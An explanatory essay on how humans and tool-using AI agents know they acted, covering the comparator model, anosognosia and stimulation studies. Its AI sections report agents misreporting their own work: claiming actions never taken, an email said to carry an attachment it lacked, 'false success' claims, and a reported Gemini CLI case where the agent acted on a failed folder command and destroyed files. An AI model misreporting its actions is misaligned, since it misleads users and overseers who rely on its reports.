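# How an agent can know that it acted: intention, feedback and self-report in humans and AI

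## Intending, acting and believing that one acted

The sense of agency is the experience or judgement of being the one who caused an action or its effect. Someone who presses a switch and sees the lamp come on has this sense without thinking about it, while someone who leans on a wall and hears a vase break in the next room may have to work out whether they caused it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the sense of agency can go wrong in two ways. People can feel that they did something they did not do, or they can do something and feel no responsibility for the outcome. These errors are possible because doing something, experiencing oneself as having done it and explicitly judging "I did that" are separate, and any of them can be present while another is missing.

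The encyclopedia uses "sense of agency" only for the experience of acting and treats the verdict that one acted as a judgement based on that experience. *The experience of agency*, a paper on how people come to attribute actions to themselves, counts both as levels of the sense of agency. The feeling of agency is an automatic registration that one is acting. The judgement of agency is a belief about who started the movement, and it draws on context, background beliefs and social norms as well as on the feeling. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that people form the judgement afterwards. The wider usage suits a comparison with AI better, because people can read the judgement a language model writes down even though nobody knows whether it feels anything when it acts.

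AI systems now also report on their own actions. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text. An AI agent is a language model with access to other software, so it can edit files, send email or book flights. When it finishes a task, it tells the user what it did, but sometimes it reports actions it did not take.

### Five parts of an action

A woman posts a letter on her way to work, and an AI agent's user wants a report saved as a file. In each case, five events normally happen in sequence.

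| Part | Posting a letter | Saving a file |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | She means to post it this morning | The agent's text includes a plan to save the report |
| Command | Her brain sends the motor command to her arm and hand | The model writes a request to a file-writing program |
| Execution | Her arm moves and her fingers let go | The program runs the write operation |
| Effect | The letter lies in the box | The file is on the disk with the right contents |
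| Belief or report | "I posted it" | "I have saved the file" |

Where execution ends and effect begins depends on how one describes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson: someone flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. For Davidson, this is one action under three descriptions, and it is intentional only under the first two. He concluded that people never do more than move their bodies, and that "the rest is up to nature". The woman controls whether she lets go of the letter over the slot. She has less control over whether it drops into the box, and hardly any over whether it reaches the addressee. Anyone checking "I posted it" must therefore first decide which effect the sentence refers to. The same applies to claims about files, since a file can exist but be empty.

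A model's "belief" can mean whatever its later text and requests presuppose, without implying anything about its inner life. For example, an agent that later emails a colleague the location of a file is acting as if the file were there.

### How a tool-using language model acts

A model on its own produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Its examples include writing a file, which a model can describe but only a tool can do.

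Tool use works as a loop. A developer sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required input format. If the next step needs a tool, the model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in its inputs. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the operation and records the output as a tool result, which is usually also text. The harness then sends the whole conversation, including the call and result, back to the model, which continues from there. The loop normally stops when the model replies without a tool call, and that reply is the report the user reads. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same flow in five steps. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers without involving the developer's software.

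In the file example, the model might write that it will save the report, then emit a call with a file name and the contents. The harness performs the write and returns a line such as "file written", and the model reports to the user that the file is saved. The model receives a description of the developer's tool beforehand and the result afterwards, but never the tool's code, so its only information about what happened on the disk is what the result describes.

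*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this loop. In its model, the agent cannot see the true state of its environment, so it maintains a belief state instead. In each round, it forms a plan from its belief and its goal and turns the plan into an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a partial observation of the new state. Finally, the agent computes a new belief from the old belief, its memory, the action, a reward signal and the observation. The model does not specify how much weight the agent gives the action relative to the observation, and an agent that relies on the action alone will believe that something was done because it asked for it to be done.

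Lin and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty with a "turn off lights" command that works 90% of the time and has no effect the other 10%, because of network delays or system errors. An agent that always reported success without checking would be wrong one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all its reports are true over ten such commands is only about 35%.

### How the parts come apart

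An intention may never become a command. A person who means to mail a letter can leave it in a coat pocket for a week, and an AI agent can write that it will now save a file but end its reply without a tool call, so the file isn't saved. A command can also be issued but incomplete. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook. The agent wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but its tool call sent the email without an attachment.

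A command to move can also fail to produce the movement. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), reprinted a clinical account of a patient who had no feeling in his limbs. When the physician blocked a movement while the patient's eyes were closed, the patient believed that the limb had moved where he intended. An AI agent's command can similarly fail when a tool crashes or a harness denies permission. The agent is often better placed than the patient to detect the failure, because software can report errors. For example, the tool runner that Anthropic supplies to developers catches a tool's error and returns the message to the model in a result with an error flag.

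It is harder to notice when an action is carried out but doesn't have its intended effect. The woman lets go of the letter, but it catches in the slot. A write operation runs without an error, but it saves the file to a temporary folder that disappears when the session ends. The user is then left without the file, even though every signal up to that point was good.

An agent can also produce an effect without believing that it has. Someone may post a letter while thinking of something else, then look for it that evening. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies without knowing whether he is succeeding. Davidson held that if the ten copies come out, the man is making them intentionally, though other philosophers dispute this when he has only one try. In software, the agent usually lacks the correct belief because it received a misleading result. *Verified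 Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with operations that take effect even though the agent receives an error, a timeout or an out-of-date reading. If the agent then retries without checking, it can perform the same operation twice.

Lastly, an agent can believe it acted when it did not. *Observation inflation as source confusion*, a paper on false memories of action, points out that people sometimes remember locking a door or taking medication when they only imagined doing so. When an AI agent makes a similar mistake, it can do damage because its next actions build on the false belief. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a July 2025 complaint by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, about Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant. By his account, a command to create a folder failed, the assistant carried on as if the folder existed, and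 the file moves that followed overwrote all but one of his files. The entry is based on Gupta's own report and a purported log of the session. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment contradicts the claim. Measurements of how often this happens now exist for several models and tasks.

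English tenses mark a related difference between doing something and having done it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can be crossing the street and never finish crossing it. Similarly, an agent that has just emitted a tool call has fair grounds for saying "I am saving the file", but the call alone is not enough to justify "I have saved it".

### Plans, calls, results and claims in one text

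By the time an agent writes its final message, the model's input holds the user's request, the agent's plans, its tool calls, the results and any claims it made along the way, all in a single sequence. The full record of a run is its transcript. A human brain has more to work with. It has a copy of its own motor command and it has sensations from the moving limb, and in the standard account a comparator, a process that checks predicted against actual feedback, uses the two together. Whatever checking a language model does, it has to do by reading one stream in which its own intentions and the news from outside sit side by side. (Results can include images too, but these enter the same stream.)

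A tool result has a different type from a tool call, and in OpenAI's format each result should carry the identifier of the corresponding call. Developers can also switch on a strict mode, which requires every call to match the declared schema. These rules don't apply to what the model says in its final message. One of OpenAI's sample answers gives the temperatures in Paris and Bogotá and ends with "I've sent that email to Bob." A model could write those last words after a result that confirmed delivery, after an empty result, or after no call at all, and the message would be equally well formed. The format also doesn't guarantee that a result is informative. The developer decides whether it is structured data, an error code or a line of plain text, and the model has to interpret it. "OK" might mean that the mail server delivered the message, or only that it accepted the request.

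In practice, models do not ignore their tool results, though the message format would allow it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when the tool result states it, and that they make up values mostly when nothing in their input states that something went wrong. The link between what a model claims and what its tool returned therefore comes from the model's training and from what the tool's builders chose to include in the result, not from the message format.

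### Did it happen, did I cause it, did I mean to?

"I have saved the file" seems to make one claim. It makes three, and different evidence bears on each.

One finds out whether an effect occurred by checking the world. Anthropic's guide to testing AI agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also mentions WebArena, a set of test tasks on websites, which for some tasks checks that an order was actually placed, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

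Observing an effect does not show an agent who caused it. The letter may be gone because the woman's husband took it. The file may be on the disk because an earlier run put it there, or because the user saved a copy after the agent's own call failed. To say "I did it", an agent has to connect the effect to its own command and rule out other causes, which is why the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the core of the sense of agency as a form of causal inference.

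The question of intention remains open even after that. The woman may have scooped up the letter with a pile of bills and posted it by accident. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes, reach toward nearby objects with their own hand but experience the movements as involuntary and disown them. In the Gemini case, if Gupta's account is right, the agent planned to move the files into a folder, but its commands destroyed them. Another of Davidson's examples seems harder still. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, but most people would still hesitate to say that he killed his enemy intentionally, because the death came about in a way that had nothing to do with his plan.

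A reader of an agent's report needs all three answers because each affects a different decision. Suppose an agent reports that it has cancelled a customer's duplicate order. If the order is still open, the customer pays twice. Whether the agent cancelled it affects whether anyone should rely on the agent next time. If the customer had already cancelled the order herself, the agent's tool may be broken, and checking the order's status would not reveal the fault. If the agent cancelled this order while trying to cancel another, the other order is still open and the report does not mention it. Courts face a similar problem with human defendants. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a verdict of guilty or not guilty a third-person judgement of agency, which can draw on the defendant's own account or go against it. The user of an AI agent can likewise compare the agent's account with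 the transcript and the state of the environment.

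## How the brain compares a predicted movement with the feedback

The comparator model is the best-known account of how the brain combines the copy of its motor command with the sensations from the moving limb. Physiologists first proposed it to explain how animals keep a steady view of the world while they move. Researchers later used it to explain how people control their limbs, and then why people feel that they are the ones moving them.

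### From goal to mismatch

Suppose the woman posting her letter has her hand 20 cm from the slot. *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) describes a version of the model in which the process starts with a goal, or desired state, which here is her hand at the slot. The inverse model works out the motor command that should achieve that state, and her view of the slot helps to fine-tune the command. The command travels to her muscles, while a copy of it, the efference copy, stays in the brain and serves as input to the forward model.

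The forward model predicts where the arm will be and what the movement will look and feel like. When the arm moves, part of the actual feedback is reafference, which her own movement causes, and part may come from the world, for example if a passer-by bumps her elbow. The comparator subtracts the predicted feedback from the actual feedback. If nobody bumped her and the forward model is accurate, almost nothing remains. A large remainder is a sign that something other than her command affected the arm.

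The brain has no direct access to the arm's true position, so it estimates the position from the commands it has sent, its predictions and the feedback. Most of this happens without awareness. Blakemore and colleagues describe an experiment in which people pointed at a target that sometimes jumped by several degrees while their eyes were moving. The participants never noticed the jump, but their hands corrected for it. Blakemore and colleagues propose that people are normally aware of their goals and of the predicted consequences of their movements, but largely unaware of the actual feedback as long as the movement succeeds. If that is right, a person's experience of what they did is mostly a prediction, even when everything goes well.

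### Three comparisons

The full model contains three comparisons, and they do different work.

| Comparison | When the brain can make it | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Desired state with estimated state | During and after the movement | Control: correcting the error that remains |
| Desired state with predicted state | Before any feedback arrives | Control: adjusting the command early |
| Predicted feedback with actual feedback | After the feedback arrives | Self-attribution: telling one's own movements from outside events |

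The second comparison matters because feedback takes time to arrive, and a fast movement may be nearly over before it does. In *Moving without sensory feedback*, Bruno, Castellani and colleagues (2022) tested how far people rely on prediction when they have no feedback. They inflated a tourniquet on the arms of ten volunteers. After 20 to 25 minutes, such a block stops touch and position sense, but the nerve fibres that carry commands to the muscles keep working for another 3 to 10 minutes. During those minutes, the volunteers tapped out five-number sequences with a hand they could neither feel nor see, while the researchers delivered magnetic pulses to one of two brain areas. Pulses over the dorsal premotor cortex, where the researchers suspected the predictions arise, led to more errors and worse timing. Pulses over a parietal area that combines sensory signals did not worsen performance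 further once sensation had gone. The premotor cortex also helps to prepare movements, so the pulses may have disrupted more than the predictions.

*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) points out that in the original version of the model, by the psychologist Chris Frith, the comparison took place before the action had any effect and served mainly to control the action by adjusting commands in time. Later versions tied the sense of agency to the third comparison. The brain can also use a mismatch in that comparison to correct the current command and retrain the forward model.

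Because the comparisons are separate, a person can control their movements well without having a normal sense of agency. Some patients with schizophrenia make the movements they intended but feel that an outside force started them. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that these patients are aware of the goal and the movement, but not of the limb's predicted position.

### From eye movements to the feeling of acting

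In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz investigated why the world seems to stand still when people move their eyes, even though its image moves across the retina. He argued that the brain uses the command to the eyes to predict how the image will shift, and that the visual system subtracts the predicted shift. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, trace the comparator to two 1950 papers, one by Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt and the other by Roger Sperry. Both inferred that some mechanism must cancel the sensory effects of an animal's own movements. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt described it as a sum in which the efference copy is positive and the incoming signal is negative. If the two are equal, they cancel; otherwise, the remainder passes to higher centres. Sperry called the internal signal "corollary discharge", and many authors now use that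 term and "efference copy" interchangeably.

Donald MacKay objected in 1966 that exact cancellation of the predicted feedback would demand implausible accuracy. Cancellation should also leave someone feeling nothing when they run a finger over a smooth, uniform surface, because they can predict the sensation almost perfectly, yet they feel a stationary surface. MacKay thought that the brain evaluates the feedback from a movement rather than deleting it. The finger example is still an objection to any theory in which perfectly predicted feedback produces no sensation.

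The link to self-attribution came from psychiatry. In 1978 Irwin Feinberg proposed that faulty internal signals might leave patients with schizophrenia unable to tell movements they generate from movements caused by something else, and Frith developed a similar idea from 1987 on. Meanwhile, researchers modelling the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, worked out how a network could learn forward and inverse models, and Daniel Wolpert and others used such models to explain how the brain estimates the state of the body. Frith, Wolpert and Sarah-Jayne Blakemore combined the two lines of research in the late 1990s, when they studied why people can't tickle themselves. Christensen and Grünbaum found no paper before 2005 that explicitly used the comparator to explain the sense of agency.

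### Weighing a prediction against feedback

In the model, x is the current estimate of the hand's position, u is the motor command and y is the actual feedback.

- Predicted position: p = f(x, u)
- Predicted feedback: q = h(p)
- Prediction error: e = y − q
- New estimate: x′ = p + K × e

Here f describes how the arm responds to commands, and h describes what each position looks and feels like. K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the error moves the estimate. If the feedback gives the position directly in centimetres, then q equals p, and the best value is K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction (its standard deviation squared) and R is the variance of the feedback. With this value, the rule averages the prediction and the feedback, weighting each by its precision (one divided by its variance). This is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, a standard method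 for tracking an object from noisy measurements.

Suppose that the brain commands the arm to move 20 cm, but the arm stays where it is. The prediction is 20 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The feedback is 0 cm, so the error is −20 cm. If the feedback is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 4 cm, then K is 1/17 and the new estimate is about 18.8 cm, close to the full movement even though the arm has not moved. If the feedback is precise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, then K is 0.8 and the estimate falls to 4 cm. With no feedback, K is zero and the estimate stays at 20 cm. K is the weight on observation that Lin and colleagues did not specify in their model of an AI agent.

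The rule assumes that the arm moved as commanded, to within about a centimetre, and that any mismatch between prediction and feedback comes from ordinary noise. But with the poor feedback, noise should typically produce a mismatch of about 4 cm, and the actual mismatch is almost five times that. A better system would also allow for a separate cause, such as someone holding the arm.

Suppose that something blocks the arm completely once in every thousand attempts. Even when the feedback is poor, feedback of 0 cm is roughly 130,000 times more likely if the arm is blocked than if it moved normally. The probability that the arm is blocked is then over 99%, so the estimated movement should be close to zero. If blockages happen only once in a million attempts, the same feedback leaves their probability at about 12%. These figures are invented, but they show that the estimate should depend on how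 common failures are as well as on the quality of the feedback. A system that assigns failure no probability, or far too little, will average the feedback with its prediction even when the feedback is strong evidence that the action never happened. This error is one possible reason why some paralysed patients believe that they have moved.

### Why self-produced touch feels weaker

Most of the experimental evidence for the third comparison comes from sensory attenuation, the finding that a sensation feels weaker when people cause it themselves. *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!*, a paper on self-tickling in dreams, describes an early test from 1971 by Weiskrantz and colleagues. They built a tickling device that people could operate themselves, that could move a person's hand for them, or that someone else could operate. Active self-tickling was the least effective and tickling by another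 person the most. When the device moved the person's hand, the result fell in between, so both the command to move and the feeling of the moving hand seem to contribute to the attenuation.

In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) used two robots to test whether a self-produced touch feels weaker simply because movement dulls all sensation. Participants moved one robot's arm with their left hand, and the other robot stroked a piece of foam across their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch produced by a robot alone.

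The researchers then varied how closely the touch matched the movement. They delayed the foam by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and in other trials they rotated its path by 30, 60 or 90 degrees relative to the hand's movement (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999, *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation*). The touch became steadily more tickly as the delay grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds and the rotation from 0 to 90 degrees. The left hand always made the same movement and the right palm always received the same stimulus, so a general dulling of touch can't explain the difference. The researchers concluded from the robot study that the tickliness is proportional to the prediction error. None of the participants had noticed the delays, so a mismatch can change how a touch feels without changing what people believe about its cause.

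Blakemore and colleagues also scanned six volunteers while a piece of foam on a rod touched their left palm. Either the volunteer, using the right hand, or an experimenter moved the rod. In other periods the volunteer moved the rod without it touching the palm, or did nothing. The secondary somatosensory cortex, an area that processes touch, was less active when volunteers produced the touch themselves than when the experimenter did. Activity in the cerebellum correlated with activity in the touch areas during self-produced touch, but not when the experimenter moved the rod. This fits the idea that the cerebellum supplies the prediction, though a correlation in six people can't establish which area influences which.

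Cemeljic, Job and Kilteni (2024) tested the prediction more directly in *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception*. They applied forces to participants' left index finger while the right hand reached toward it. The forces felt weaker as the right hand approached, weakest at contact, and normal again afterwards. When participants made similar reaches without expecting the hands to touch, the weakening disappeared.

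The prediction also adapts to delayed feedback. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, participants stroked their own forearm through a pair of robots, once without a delay and once with a 150-millisecond delay, and said which stroke was more ticklish. After exposure to the delay, they chose the delayed stroke less often. Their forward models had apparently adapted to predict a later touch.

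Other findings fit less well with the idea that the brain subtracts a precise prediction from the feedback. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that people were less ticklish to another person's touch if they touched themselves at the same time. Their own motor command could not have predicted the other person's touch in detail, and the paper proposes a more general inhibition instead. People also usually know when a touch that they trigger will arrive, and external stimuli feel weaker when a cue announces them. Some of the weakening in older studies may therefore come from knowing when the touch will arrive, regardless of who causes it.

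People could not tickle themselves even during a body-swap illusion, according to a study described in Discover's *Why We Can't Tickle Ourselves*. Participants wore goggles that showed the scene from the experimenter's viewpoint, so that the experimenter's hand felt like their own. Van Doorn, one of the researchers, considers the result evidence against the standard account based on prediction. But the illusion did not change the motor command, so the brain could still have used an efference copy to predict the touch.

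In some experiments the expected weakening did not appear. Christensen and Grünbaum cite a study by Chronicle and Glover in which magnetic pulses to the primary motor cortex made a muscle twitch, which caused a ticklish touch on the skin. The touch did not feel weaker, even though the participant's own muscle produced it. Christensen and Grünbaum infer from this and similar results that the efference copy arises at an earlier stage than the primary motor cortex, perhaps in premotor areas. On this view it isn't a literal copy of the final command, and the brain may compute it from the goal of the movement.

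Salomon, Szpiro-Grinberg and Lamy (2011) found the opposite effect in *Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing*. Participants searched for a target shape among moving shapes and reported its colour while they moved a computer mouse, which controlled one of the shapes. Their accuracy was 80.4% when they happened to control the target and 71.3% when they controlled another shape. Adding two more shapes to the display lowered their accuracy by about 8 percentage points when they didn't control the target, but made no reliable difference when they did. A second group, who watched the same displays without controlling anything, showed no such advantage. If the brain dampened every predictable consequence of an action, a self-controlled shape should have been harder to follow. The study analysed only 11 people in its main experiment and measured accuracy, not how strong the shapes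 looked, so it does not contradict the touch results. But it does make it risky to treat weakened sensation as a general sign that an event was self-caused.

### Is the motor signal enough?

Christensen and Grünbaum accept that the brain has comparators for controlling movement, but they doubt that a comparator produces the feeling of moving. They first distinguish a narrow sense of agency, for a bodily movement such as lifting a finger, from a broad sense of agency, for the movement's effects in the world, such as ringing a doorbell. The same press of a button might ring a bell or turn on a light, and a car engine starts a moment after the driver turns the key. To predict such effects, a person needs to know how bells and engines work, and a mechanism that turns motor signals into expected sensations of the limb has no obvious access to that knowledge.

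In their view, nearly all experiments on the sense of agency concern its broad form, because they manipulate a tone or an image on a screen. The tickling experiments do concern touch on the body, but in them a closer match between prediction and feedback makes the sensation weaker, whereas it is supposed to make the sense of agency stronger. Nobody has proposed the extra step that would turn a weaker sensation into a stronger sense of agency.

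Christensen and Grünbaum offer a simpler alternative for the narrow sense of agency, the motor-signal model, in which people feel that they are moving because the brain has issued a motor command, or an efference copy of one, and no comparison is necessary. In one version of the model, a mismatch between prediction and feedback can weaken this feeling afterwards, but a match doesn't strengthen it.

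If a machine makes a movement for someone and it matches what the person's brain predicted, the comparator model implies that the movement should feel voluntary. Under the motor-signal model, it should feel voluntary only if the person also issued a command. Christensen and Grünbaum tried twice to create the illusion that such a movement was voluntary.

In the first experiment, nine people rested their left hand in a mechanical device. They had to lift their index finger when a green light came on and keep it still when a yellow light did. About 80% of the lights were green, so people got into the habit of moving. In half of the trials, the device lifted the finger at about the time the person would have. Electrodes on the forearm recorded whether the muscle was active, and after each trial the participants reported whether they themselves had moved. Of the 3,600 trials, roughly 720 had a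 yellow light. People claimed to have moved without any muscle activity in only 11 of these yellow-light trials, and in most of those 11 the device had not lifted the finger. The opposite error, denying a movement that the electrodes had recorded, occurred in 27 yellow-light trials.

The second experiment was designed to leave people with a prediction they did not act on. A first light signalled 16 participants to prepare to lift the thumb, the index finger or both, and a second light signalled them to move. The second light confirmed the plan in 60% of the trials and changed it at the last moment in the rest. In some of the changed trials, the device then lifted the finger the person had originally planned to lift. Technical problems ruined two participants' data. The other 14 made 540 movements each and almost never claimed the device's movement as their own.

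Christensen and Grünbaum argue that these results are more likely under the motor-signal model than under the comparator model, but they admit that failing to produce an illusion doesn't prove much.

### How a defender can reply

The most direct reply is that the experiments never produced the required match between predicted movement and feedback. In the second experiment, the device always moved 250 milliseconds after the go signal, while people's reaction times varied, so the movement often came too early or too late. Brain recordings suggested that participants sensed the device's movement as a separate event. The comparator model also implies no illusion under those conditions, so the results can't favour one model over the other. Christensen and Grünbaum themselves suggest triggering the device at the right moment, perhaps by using brain activity to detect when a person is about to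 move.

A defender can also question whether the brain made any prediction to match. Someone who correctly keeps still at a yellow light may never have issued a command to move, and it is unclear when, between planning and moving, an efference copy arises. In the second experiment, the plan changed so often that participants may have learned not to commit to it.

People can feel in control of a movement without noticing its actual course, which is an older objection to the comparator model. In a study by Fourneret and Jeannerod, people drew a line with a hidden hand while a computer bent the line on the screen. They compensated for every deviation but could report it only when it reached about 15 degrees. In *The case for the comparator model*, Carruthers (2010) replies that the model requires the brain to use the feedback, but doesn't require the person to be aware of it. The participants'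 accurate corrections show that their brains did use it. He gives a similar answer to the finding that people report starting to move about 80 milliseconds before they do. They gave these reports afterwards, he argues, so the feeling of agency could have arisen later and been assigned to the earlier moment.

Carruthers also discusses two patients, I.W. and G.L., who lost their senses of touch and body position after an illness. Both feel that they control their bodies, but they normally watch their limbs when they move, so they still get visual feedback. When researchers showed G.L. a video of herself gesturing during a conversation, she said that she had not felt in control of those gestures when she made them. This is hard to explain if motor signals alone produce the sense of agency, because her brain must have sent the commands. The evidence is only one patient's remark about one kind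 of movement, though, and Carruthers calls for a more systematic test.

His defence fits all the data only if he adjusts the comparator model case by case, and he concedes that there is no principled way to tell in advance which version will apply. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019), in *A match does not make a sense*, add that even a reliable match would not be enough. They argue that a match shows that two signals are equal, or at most lets the brain classify an event as "self-produced". To experience oneself as an agent, one also has to represent one's action as the cause of the event, and the comparison alone doesn't provide that representation.

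James's patient, who had no feeling in his limbs, believed that his blocked limb had moved. This is hard to explain with a strict comparator, because no feedback arrived that could match the prediction. The motor-signal model explains it easily, because the command alone produces the feeling and there was no error signal to weaken it. A defender of the comparator can reply that without feedback K is zero, so the estimated position is simply the predicted one. But the defender must then give up the claim that a sense of having moved always requires a match.

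## Believing one acted when nothing happened

James's patient, who believed he had moved his limb, could neither feel nor see that it had stayed still. Other people make the same mistake with far more evidence available. Some stroke patients say they have moved a paralysed arm while it lies still in front of them. Surgeons can produce a similar belief with an electrode, and healthy people who only imagine an action may later remember performing it.

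### Electrodes and magnetic pulses

Surgeons who remove brain tumours sometimes keep the patient awake and apply weak currents to the exposed brain to check which tissue they need to spare. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) reports on seven such patients. When the researchers stimulated the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move the hand, arm or foot on the opposite side. Stimulating the same region on the left made patients want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had made these movements, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity.

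Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, quotes a patient who felt a desire to lick his lips when the current was low. At a higher current he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" He took it for granted that he had spoken.

Stimulating the premotor cortex, which lies further forward, had the opposite effect. Patients' mouths and limbs moved, but they firmly denied having moved. One man flexed his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything. Desmurget and colleagues concluded that both the conscious intention to move and the awareness of moving come from parietal activity that precedes the movement.

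People with brain tumours may not have typical brains, however, so Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010), in *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, looked for a similar illusion in healthy volunteers. They blocked the nerves of the arm with a tourniquet in ten people and the nerves of the legs with a spinal anaesthetic in six others. Once the volunteers could neither feel nor move the limb, they closed their eyes and received half-second bursts of magnetic pulses over different parts of the brain. After each burst they rated how strongly they felt a movement from 0 to 5, where 5 was the sensation that pulses over the primary motor cortex had caused before the block, when the limb did twitch.

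Pulses over either the primary motor cortex or the dorsal premotor cortex still made people feel that the limb moved. In the arm experiment, the block weakened the sensation produced by motor cortex pulses but not the one produced by premotor pulses. Christensen and colleagues infer that the premotor pulses set off an efference copy, which people perceive as movement. This fits the motor-signal model, in which a command is enough to produce the feeling of moving.

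Desmurget and colleagues produced the illusion by stimulating the parietal cortex but not the premotor cortex, while Christensen and colleagues found the reverse. Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Most of the parietal sites stimulated in the surgical patients lay further to the side than the one the magnetic pulses reached, and the surgical currents lasted four seconds. But Christensen and colleagues find it surprising that a patient could fail to notice his own arm flexing, since healthy people easily notice a single twitch from a magnetic pulse. They suspect that the tumours, or possibly sedatives, dulled the patients' awareness. Their own experiment is limited because it measured a sensation, and a volunteer with a tourniquet on his arm can rate an illusory movement at 3 without believing that the arm moved.

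In both studies, participants were stimulated while they were not trying to do anything. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020) gave 12 surgical patients a task so that they had a real intention. The patients kept manipulating a cylindrical handle with the right hand. Eight of them also commented on their performance as they went, saying "OK" while the movement went normally and "STOP" when they had difficulty.

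Stimulation of the premotor cortex completely stopped the hand, yet in eight of nine such trials the patients went on saying "OK". The researchers questioned four more patients just after the stimulation, and all four answered that they had done the task correctly. Stimulation of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, also completely stopped the hand, but those patients said "STOP" every time. Interrupting a movement therefore doesn't by itself prevent people from knowing that they have stopped.

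Fornia and colleagues offer two explanations for the patients in the 2009 study who moved but denied it. Those patients had not intended to move, so their brains may have had no efference copy to compare with the feedback. Or the current that moved the limb may also have disabled the tissue that monitors movement. Both explanations treat the premotor cortex as part of a comparator. The evidence is still thin. The results rest on 13 usable premotor trials, different patients received the two kinds of stimulation, and there were no catch trials to show whether some people would have said "OK" regardless.

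### Paralysed patients who say they have moved

A stroke in one half of the brain can paralyse the opposite side of the body, which is called hemiplegia. Some people with hemiplegia don't acknowledge that they are paralysed. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski named this anosognosia in 1914, from the Greek for lack of knowledge of illness. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, reports it in 10–18% of patients with one-sided weakness soon after a stroke. Most reported cases involve damage to the right hemisphere and a paralysed left side.

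*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes a patient, CR, who always claimed that her left arm moved without any problem. When an examiner asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds she seemed satisfied with the result.

Not everyone with anosognosia is like CR. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, describe patients who admit that they are paralysed but try to walk, and others who deny it but stay in bed. Some know that their leg is paralysed but not their arm. Garbarini and Pia (2013) write in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* that some patients who deny their paralysis never experience an illusory movement. A theory therefore has to explain both why patients fail to notice that the limb stays still and why some of them believe that it moved.

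Three accounts place the fault at different points in the comparator model. Kenneth Heilman proposed that these patients no longer form an intention to move the limb. The comparator works, but it receives no prediction of movement, so a motionless arm produces no mismatch. Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert proposed that the intention and prediction are normal. The patient feels that the movement has begun as planned, and feedback that would contradict this is missing, because the stroke damaged the areas that process it or because the patient ignores that side of space. Anna Berti and her collaborators agree that the intention is normal but locate the damage in the comparator. In *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits* (2015), Berti, Garbarini and Pia describe the result as a false belief that arises from a normal intention when the brain cannot check its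 prediction against feedback.

| Account | Intention to move | Feedback from the limb | Comparator | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilman | Missing | Available | Works, but has no prediction to check | Failure to notice the paralysis |
| Frith | Normal | Lost or ignored | Works, but has no feedback to check | Failure to notice, and the belief of having moved |
| Berti | Normal | May be available | Damaged | Failure to notice, and the belief of having moved |

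Heilman's account has a gap that is apparent without any experiment. If CR never intended to move her arm, it is hard to see why she was satisfied that she had moved it.

### Do the patients intend to move?

In early tests, researchers looked for signs of an intention in muscles that still worked. When healthy people squeeze something with one hand, the chest muscles on both sides contract. In 1994, Gold, Adair, Jacobs and Heilman reported that a single patient with anosognosia contracted both chest muscles when he squeezed with his good hand, but neither when he tried with his weak one. This suggested that he had formed no intention to squeeze with the weak hand. But he could still squeeze a little with it, so Berti and her collaborators questioned whether he had anosognosia at all. They recorded from the neck muscles of another single patient and found that the muscle on the paralysed side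 did become active when the patient tried to reach with that arm.

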